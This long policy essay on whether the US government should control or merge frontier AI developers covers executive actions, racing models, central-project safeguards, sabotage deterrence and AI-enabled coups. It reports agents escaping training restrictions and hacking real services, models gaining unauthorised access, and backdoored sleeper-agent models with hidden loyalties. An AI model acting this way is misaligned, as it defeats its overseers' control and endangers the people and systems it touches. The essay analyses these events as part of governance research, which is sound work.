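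There is a reasonable case for official involvement, because intelligence agencies may know that a proposed customer has been infiltrated or that a particular utility urgently needs help. But the June order referred to selecting trusted partners in collaboration, which is different from a government veto. If the report was right, officials had acquired that veto without announcing any legal basis for it, and a customer they rejected might not know whom to ask for a reason.

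On 4 August the White House showed leading companies the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieces together some of the contents from sources and press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Companies would submit nearly finished models, and officials from several agencies would review them.

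During the review, the company would reportedly hold the model in a secure environment, log access to it and limit its own employees' use. This is stricter than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it would restrict internal use as well as release. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how strict the limits are or whether a company could suspend them to continue its research.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This spares smaller developers some delay but also excludes the Chinese models that worry US officials. Companies that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. That would be a strange result for a safety scheme, since it could favour the largest developers while leaving open models unexamined.

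Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants enforceable public rules, while Thierer fears a hidden licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency that people can question. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Officials might reasonably keep test questions and hacking thresholds secret to stop developers from training for the tests and attackers from learning from them. That reasoning does not apply to the deadlines, the names of the reviewing agencies or a company's right to object.

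### Self-policing and a task force

In September the White House moved further towards voluntary commitments with an accord that relied heavily on companies to police themselves. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that White House officials believe outside audits and direct reporting to company boards can be nearly as effective as government oversight, because both have consequences under securities law. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety checks can face lawsuits and regulatory action. Anthropic's share offering in November strengthened this argument. But securities law protects shareholders, and a company can truthfully disclose to them a danger that falls mainly on other people.

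On 29 September Trump also signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend a policy, so it should report around the start of February 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, said fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. He thought AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies.

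The administration is divided. Curi describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as encouraging some oversight, while Michael and Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the new AI czar, is supposed to bring them together. The Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews, which have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

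### How well officials used their powers

The executive acted quickly, but the courts were slow to check it. Lin temporarily blocked one designation of Anthropic within 23 days of Hegseth's determination. The Washington court refused to suspend the other, citing an active military conflict and the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its final ruling came 206 days after the determination. In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's seizure. After 206 days, a court could easily be ruling on a model the company has already replaced.

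The evidence on expertise is mixed. The National Security Agency and CAISI have skills that no ordinary regulator could build in a few months. But in its memo, the Pentagon gave no technical account of how Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and did not explain why its own tests would miss a hidden fault. In June officials learned of the suspected weakness in Fable 5 from a company. A 30-day review may also be too short for difficult questions. METR's fieldwork at Anthropic took eleven weeks, although a test for one kind of hacking would be narrower.

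The government's record on consistency was worse. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic, while government lawyers defended the company's exclusion. This has an innocent explanation, since the Pentagon can distrust a model in combat that another agency finds useful for checking software. Anthropic had no such explanation for the combination of threats it received in February. Responsibility for reviewing models also shifted. The June order had the National Security Agency decide which models were covered, the August framework reportedly involved several agencies, and by October Commerce was managing the reviews. Such shifts matter because a developer preparing a release needs to know which official can settle a disagreement.

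The public learned least where companies cooperated. Commerce published a page announcing new testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, but soon took it down. Far more is known about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because the company sued. Even then, Anthropic did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it, according to its brief to the Washington appeals court (Anthropic, 2026). A company that settles privately may get its model back sooner, but voters and competitors learn much less about what officials demanded.

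These failings do not prove that a government could never control advanced AI well. They come from one administration that was improvising with old statutes and no dedicated agency, and its secret reviews may have prevented harm that nobody can report. The year's disputes also did not test whether the federal government could run a frontier developer, because nobody ordered a company to stop a training run, hand over its weights or accept officials as managers, and Anthropic obeyed the June directive despite disagreeing with it.

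In February Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because, as he told the company, he had many other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only company with an adequate model, exclusion would have hurt the armed forces more than the developer, and he would have had to rely on the Defense Production Act or a seizure, where the law is least certain. If Congress wants a president to be able to stop or command a dominant developer, it would do better to authorise the specific orders now and entitle the company to evidence and a fast hearing. A president acting under such a law would be in the strongest position Jackson described, and the courts would have clear limits to enforce.

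## Does central control reduce racing and make the systems safer?

Even a lawful and well-run takeover would make AI safer only if public ownership changed how engineers build it. Supporters of merging the companies' work into one project expect that it would, because they think companies neglect safety for fear of losing to one another. A single project would end that domestic competition but still face rivals abroad, and its engineers would start with the same imperfect methods for alignment, or making a system do what its operators intend.

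### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed this fear as a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

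A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, *μ*, determines how much ability counts compared with recklessness. When *μ* is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

In an example with three teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, no team knows its own ability or the others'. If they all start with complete safety, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ *μ*, or 0.005. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so its expected gain is also 0.005. The cut also adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens about a third of the time, so the expected loss is about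 0.0033. Because the gain is larger than the loss, every team makes the cut.

A team gains less from each further cut to safety, because winning is worth less when it may end in disaster. The gain disappears when *s* falls to two-thirds. At that point the chance of disaster is one in three, and all three teams are worse off than if they had kept complete safety.

The same formulas give the chance of disaster for other numbers of teams and for teams that know more, with *μ* and *e* unchanged.

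| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by gambling. More information raises it because a team that knows it is weak has to gamble to win. Less enmity lowers the risk, and if *e* falls to 0.5, the three figures for three teams become 0%, 25% and 32%.

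Adding competitors doesn't always increase the risk. When ability matters more (*μ* = 4), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the second team. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses *s* = 0.2, while one that is a full point ahead chooses complete safety. A developer with a clear lead therefore has the least reason to cut precautions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to merge the companies both to end racing and to prevent a single winner, because the first reason is strongest when developers are level, which is when the second is weakest.

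The result on information is also relevant to the proposal to put evaluators inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time. Under this model, publishing how fast each company is moving could make the laggards more reckless. But the model assumes that every team sets its own precautions, so it does not cover a regulator that receives the same information and can impose precautions on them all.

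### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is that complete safety (*s* = 1) may be out of reach. It assumes that any team can be completely safe if it accepts a lower score. A team with no rivals would always do so, which means a single project would carry no risk. That result follows from the assumption, not from any evidence about AI. If nobody knows how to make AI completely safe, a monopoly removes only one of the reasons for taking risks.

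Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are. A real project that overestimated its own safeguards would take the same risk with or without competitors. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but real ones can also make a system follow instructions more reliably, which a bank or an army will pay for. The teams also get no warning that might persuade them to slow down before the final disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and suggest refinements, such as enmity that differs between teams and uncertainty about safety levels.

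### What private developers did in 2026

OpenAI got a warning in July, when its escaped agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

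In September an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training, and the company paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

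These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the racing model. OpenAI was within a month or two of its nearest rivals, yet it halted important work for a total of about 25 days and still tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October. But the tie may reflect work finished earlier, and both pauses followed a failure. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Outsiders can't tell whether competition caused that gap or the company misjudged the danger.

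Closing the gap takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. If it covered everything a company ran, the company would need about 20% more chips to do the same work, which is a little over two months' growth at the rate Epoch AI found for private clusters. The actual increase would be smaller because much of the work needs no such monitoring. Still, the leading developers are only about two months apart, so a company could be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

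Competition can tempt developers to weaken their safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy once explicitly let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

Anthropic's record in 2026 was not much more reassuring than OpenAI's. In July the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

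METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

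The METR finding matters more for public ownership than the incidents do. If the main reassurance is that models aren't yet capable enough to do serious harm, that reassurance will disappear as they improve, whoever owns them.

### What a merger would change at home

The clearest benefit of a merger would be more time to pause development. If three American companies are a month or two apart and the best Chinese models are about three months behind, a merged project that kept the American lead could pause for up to three months before a Chinese model caught up, while a company acting alone could pause for only a month or two before another American company overtook it. The difference is small, and it would shrink if foreign developers stole or copied the project's work.

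A merger would also reduce the number of independent attempts. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of building a system that escapes its control. The chance that at least one fails is 27%, while the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. A single project with the same 10% risk is much safer than three companies if one escaped system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but far more dangerous if the other two companies' systems could contain the escaped one.

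In practice the companies' failures are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the same general kind of failure in the same month. If one company's failure makes the others' more likely, the chance of at least one failure is below 27%, so a merger removes less risk. But the chance that all three fail is above 0.1%, so having several companies also provides less protection than it seems to.

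The same arithmetic applies to stolen model weights. A spy who wants a nearly state-of-the-art model needs to break into only one company. If each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, a merged project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed below 27%. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help. The government could protect several companies, as Forethought points out, but they would all have to meet the same standard because a spy could target the weakest.

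A central project leaves fewer targets but creates a shared point of failure, because a flaw in its one alignment method would affect every system built on its model. If several companies supplied models, a hospital or ministry could switch to another supplier while engineers repaired the fault.

Secrecy would make such a flaw harder to find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as outside evaluators in addition to METR, and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. In a classified project, outside evaluators would need security clearances and could publish only what the government allowed.

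Private companies also keep secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November study. It could have vetoed the October review too, but it removed nothing from it. A merged project would have no commercial reason to keep secrets from domestic rivals, but it would gain a legal power to punish disclosure. Outsiders would also no longer be able to compare American developers with one another, which is one of the few ways to notice that a company's safety claims are unusually weak.

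The Manhattan Project shows how little internal criticism may achieve. Some of its scientists objected to the plan to use the bomb on Japan, in the Franck Report and in a petition that the physicist Leo Szilard organised. A panel of four physicists advised the committee considering the bomb's use, but the physicists were not full members and their advice was not binding.

### Seven features for a safer project

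Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge the companies. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous if it happened.

| Feature | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Engineers report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability; staff can dissent anonymously | CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence |
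| Pause protocols | Any engineer can stop a training run at once; a longer pause needs more senior approval | The cord that stops a Toyota assembly line |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts have legal power to refuse a new training run or a new internal use | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safeguards and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general |
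| Intelligence and scenario planning | A body separate from the builders tracks rivals and plans for crises | The Pentagon's former Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification | A laboratory outside the secret core develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | A joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988 |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up research | None |

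Some of these features depend on numbers that nobody has settled. OpenAI's policy, for instance, called for new tests after each twofold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as chips), Anthropic's after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after each sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. Speed of communication matters too. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

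Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a central project could apply one set of pause thresholds without worrying that a competitor had laxer ones. But Congress could impose the same thresholds on private companies by law. Public command would also let the government change the thresholds overnight, including by relaxing them.

The board is the most demanding part of the design. Before each major step, such as training a model or letting staff use it, engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the step. She compares the safety case with the requirement in nuclear power that a designer show large-scale core meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

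As she acknowledges, nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. OpenAI holds a similar view. It wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes real safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation.

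A board that followed the rules would therefore have to stop the project until researchers made a breakthrough, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this. Her design makes AI safer partly by delaying it, which is a defensible aim. But governments would probably found the project to build AGI before anyone else, and the president who appointed the board would be under pressure to choose members with lower standards.

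Supporters of a ban point out that changing the owner does not solve the technical problem, because the new owner inherits the same training methods and monitoring tools. Public custody did not prevent an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual safeguards for the test.

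A government could help solve the technical problem by paying for more alignment research and giving researchers more compute and time. It could also do all of this through grants and regulation, without merging the companies. A merger helps to the extent that it gives the project more time and the project uses that time to work on safety.

### Deterrence by sabotage

How much time a merger gains depends on what other countries do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage an American project before it could succeed. If any state came close to superintelligence, the others would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone, and they would see both outcomes as threats to their survival.

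Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice it and respond. They would rather stabilise the standoff, for example by making the steps of escalation clear to everyone and building data centres far from cities.

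Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a national project should prepare for the possibility that a nuclear-armed country will threaten force, up to nuclear strikes, if it believes the project is close to gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires a rival to act before a project succeeds. The rival must know that the project is close and be able to stop it in time. It is hard to know this when even people who follow the industry closely can miss an acceleration inside a company. Stopping the project is also hard, because sabotage can destroy chips but not ideas, and engineers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. A rival that fears acting too late might also attack a project that was nowhere near success.

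Deterrence by sabotage depends on rival states being able to watch an AI project and attack it. Both are easier when the work is centralised in one large project on a few sites than when it is spread among several companies with data centres across the country. A merger therefore strengthens this kind of deterrence. That is an advantage if such deterrence is desirable, but an American government is unlikely to see it as one.

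### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke, a co-author of *Soft Nationalization*, and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purposes. The paper was published about two months before *Superintelligence Strategy*, so it answers the wider argument for a race and not MAIM in particular. It starts from the belief that motivates a race, that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. If that is true and rivals know it, they have a strong reason to go to war before the leader finishes. The leader also has a strong reason to hurry, which makes loss of control more likely. And a government that won would hold enough power to endanger its own democracy.

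They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Invented values for one country's outcomes illustrate the difference.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 8 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 60%. But if the country's leaders are sure they could control a superintelligence, and so value racing alone at 12, racing is better at every value of *p*, even when the rival is certain to hold back.

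The threat of sabotage makes restraint easier by reducing what a country gains from racing alone. If that value falls from 8 to 5, the country needs only 38% confidence that its rival will hold back too. Deterrence and cooperation can support each other, as long as the threats don't destroy the trust they are meant to replace.

Katzke and Futerman's case depends on what leaders believe about control. The incidents of 2026 should make a leader less certain that the winner of a race could control the AI it had built. But a leader could instead see them as early problems that a better-run national project would avoid, and this belief would push the values back towards 12.

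### How Washington and Beijing read each other

Each government also has to judge the other's intentions from what it can see, and both tend to assume the worst. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of frontier AI. A former director of the agency had also joined OpenAI's board. Chief executives had compared their products to nuclear weapons, which can sound like official policy to a reader in Beijing who already assumes that the companies and the state work together.

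American analysts draw the opposite inference from China's steering of its companies, which they often describe as effectively nationalised. Both readings are partly true. According to the essay, each side then treats the other's partial measures as hard militarisation and takes further measures of its own.

The racing model gives a rough idea of how much harm this could do. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese developer compete, with *μ* = 2 and a fairly mild enmity of 0.5. The American government then merges the three companies, leaving two teams, but the merger convinces both sides that they are in a military contest, and enmity rises to 1.

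| What the teams know | Risk with four teams, enmity 0.5 | Risk with two teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 36% | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 39% | 42% |

The extra hostility cancels almost all the benefit of having fewer teams. If the merger left enmity at 0.5, the risk with two teams would be 19% when each knows only its own ability and 23% when each also knows the other's. A national project could therefore be considerably safer than today's competition if it reassured its rival rather than frightening it.

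A merger could make an agreement with China easier, because a president who controlled the only American frontier project could order it to stop and show inspectors a single set of sites. With several private companies, the president would need legal authority over each of them before promising China anything. A licensing law would supply that authority without a merger, although inspectors would have more sites to visit.

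OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build an international safety body that might include China. The Cairo Review supports the idea but expected little from the official AI talks the two governments were preparing in June. At best, it thought, they would reach narrow understandings on matters such as incident reporting and keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists, while the main competition continued.

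Better intelligence about rivals could also reduce racing. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. She would therefore separate the analysts who track China's progress from the people building the AI, who would have a motive to exaggerate it. The American and British tests that found Kimi K3 well behind on cyberattacks are one check on such exaggeration, and they did not require a national project.

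Verification offers the best opportunity for cooperation, because both sides gain from being able to prove they are keeping a promise. In 1988, while still competing in weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic equipment for monitoring each other's nuclear explosions, 14 years after signing the treaty that the equipment was meant to verify. For AI, by one proposal's estimate, about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes of chips that enforce agreed rules, though RAND expects such controls to take several years to develop and deploy.

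The US government could start work on that equipment now, in a national laboratory and with foreign partners, because it reveals little about how to build powerful models. If the US merged the companies first, the Chinese government would have to judge the new project's intentions without a reliable way to check them.

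## What stops the government from abusing the power?

Citizens would have as much trouble as a foreign government in judging what their own government intended to do with a national AI project, and they live within reach of its police. Until now, a ruler who wanted to turn the state against its own people has needed many of them to help. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to process the paperwork and taxpayers had to keep paying, and any of them could refuse.

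On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police held back, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited citizens' resistance and the troops' passivity with making the vote possible. Armed drones at the doors would have kept the lawmakers out unless somebody had designed them to refuse such orders.

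People who help a government abuse its power can also expose it. Suppose a secret operation against the opposition needs 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, that chance rises to about 95%. The 0.7% figure makes human refusal look more reliable than it is, because fear has kept far larger groups obedient. But if the five are hand-picked loyalists, the chance of secrecy is probably even higher than 95%.

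### Coups that need few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI can replace people in most roles, one person or a small group could seize power in an established democracy. Three conditions make this more likely.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state who replaces civil servants and soldiers with AI no longer has to win over the people who held those jobs. If the systems put the leader's instructions above the law, nobody in the chain of command is left to object. A leader could make these replacements openly and give efficiency as the reason.

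Another risk is that someone inside a project could give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it matters. If the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that the army or the police use. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that engineers can already plant simpler hidden behaviour. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

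The remaining condition is exclusive access to the best AI. If only a few officials can use it to design weapons, hack, plan and persuade, they may outmatch every institution meant to check them.

Plotters could then seize power in several ways. They might take over armed forces that already rely on AI, through a command structure that gives one person control, AI systems secretly made loyal to them, or a cyberattack. They would not need every unit, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI could instead build its own weapons, although it would need factories and time, and others might notice. An elected leader could also use AI to watch opponents, sway voters and find legal pretexts for weakening the courts, until elections could no longer remove the leader.

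Safeguards against political surveillance are more urgent than safeguards against a coup by robot soldiers. A government can begin surveillance with software and the records it already holds, but such a coup would be possible only once an army depends on robot soldiers.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt rules against such misuse that bind chief executives and heads of state as well as customers. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several institutions. They say governments should define lawful uses of AI and buy it for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one planted loyalty can't reach all those systems. A single national project would make it very hard to keep several independent suppliers. Davidson and his co-authors think powerful people could agree to such rules today because none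 of them can be sure of being on the winning side of a coup. That reason weakens once a developer or president expects to have the advantage.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

A government could also escape its citizens' control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes states serve people. States have also needed people's work, taxes and military service, which gave rulers reasons to educate them and extend their political rights. AI could remove those reasons one at a time.

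AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. In the 2024 fiscal year, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from corporate income tax. If AI did most of the work and companies earned most of the income, a government could neglect schools and wages without losing much revenue. AI could also do the work of police and soldiers, and draft and interpret laws until few citizens could understand them without its help. Each step might be lawful, and popular too if crime fell and services improved. People would still vote, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring them.

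Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use by the token, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on public jobs, schools and health care. Those two countries still illustrate the danger well, since they show that a state can keep its people fairly comfortable while giving them little say.

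Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from. AI would strain them more than oil did, because it could also replace tax officials and police officers.

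Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows or reverses the decline. They leave out conflict and collective action, as if people would lose their influence without organising to keep it. American opinion gives him some support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 21% of Americans put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress in October, up from 7% in December 2025.

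But strikes and tax revolts work because a state needs the people who take part in them. Resistance will therefore be most effective early, while the state still depends on most people's work. Conflict could also give a government an excuse to claim emergency powers, so resistance doesn't guarantee a better result.

Gradual dependence is harder to remedy than a coup, because there may be no unlawful order for anyone to refuse. *Position* proposes that governments pass a token tax before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. The tax would pay for benefits, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, which is the condition the paper warns about. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that hands out the wealth from AI gains economic power over the people who rely on the payments. The public wealth funds that Sanders and Altman propose would carry the same risk.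 Equal payments that officials have no power to withhold would reduce the risk, though a later legislature could still change the law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as AI's share of the economy, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A president or a chief executive

A government and a private single winner would start with different advantages.

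| | Government with its own frontier project | Private single winner |
|---|---|---|
| What it already has | Army, police, prisons, tax records and the legal right to compel people | The best models, the engineers and a great deal of money |
| What it lacks | AI that can replace the people who might refuse an order | Armed force and the legal right to use it |
| Who can remove its leader | Voters, or the legislature through impeachment | Directors and shareholders |
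| How removal can fail | The leader manipulates the election or ignores the result | The leader controls the votes, or the company can't function without the leader |

A government needs fewer steps than a company to impose its rule by force. A company would have to build or capture an armed force while the state's army tried to stop it. A president already commands an army, and many people have a legal duty to follow the president's lawful orders. If a company and the state had equally capable AI, the state would therefore be the more immediate danger to its own citizens.

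The state's leader is easier to remove in one respect, since every adult citizen can vote and the date of the next election is fixed. But impeachment is a weak check in the United States, where removal takes two-thirds of the Senate and no president has ever been removed that way. A company's board can act within hours, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who could dismiss him.

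These comparisons assume that the state and the company remain separate. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the most influential AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, companies and the state, and maps how each can check the others. People check the state by voting, protesting and refusing to convict as jurors. Companies check it by lobbying and by owning infrastructure that officials need. A national project that absorbed the leading developers would remove much of the companies' leverage, and AI police would make protest less effective, so limiting the state's power would depend more on voting and juries.

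A company that won the race to build advanced AI would still face a government with reason to fear it, but a government that owned the only frontier project would have no comparable rival at home. Government control is safer than private control only while courts, legislatures and elections can still overrule the person in charge.

### Whom Americans trust

Polls suggest that neither the government nor companies have most Americans' trust on AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The first question was about effectiveness, so some of the distrust of government may reflect doubts about its competence rather than fear of abuse. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will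 ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts about the government among majorities in every age group.

People trust business less when asked about those in charge. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Semafor reports that only 27% of adults in a Gallup and Bentley University poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) suggests that voters fear the industry more than the state.

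Trust in government also seems to depend on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats, with a Republican in the White House, had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults think neither party can be trusted to do a good job on AI and that 31% approve of how Trump is handling it. If people accept a public AI project only while their own party runs it, the project will lose their support when the other party takes office.

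When Fox News asked voters in late 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. A national project under presidential command would give the job to the least popular of the four. People prefer someone outside both government and industry. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. More than half left out the experts, so expertise alone would not make a supervisory board legitimate.

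### Checks on a public project

The usual proposal for preventing one person from misusing a national project is to require several people to approve its most dangerous uses, as two officers must turn their keys to launch a nuclear missile. How well this works depends on who chooses the keyholders. Suppose an independent keyholder has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, and one chosen for loyalty has a 70% chance. Either kind has a 90% chance of approving an urgent, lawful order, and all keyholders decide separately.

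| Order and keyholders | One key | Three of five keys | All five keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful order, independent keyholders | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Unlawful order, loyal keyholders | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| Lawful urgent order | 90% | 99% | 59% |

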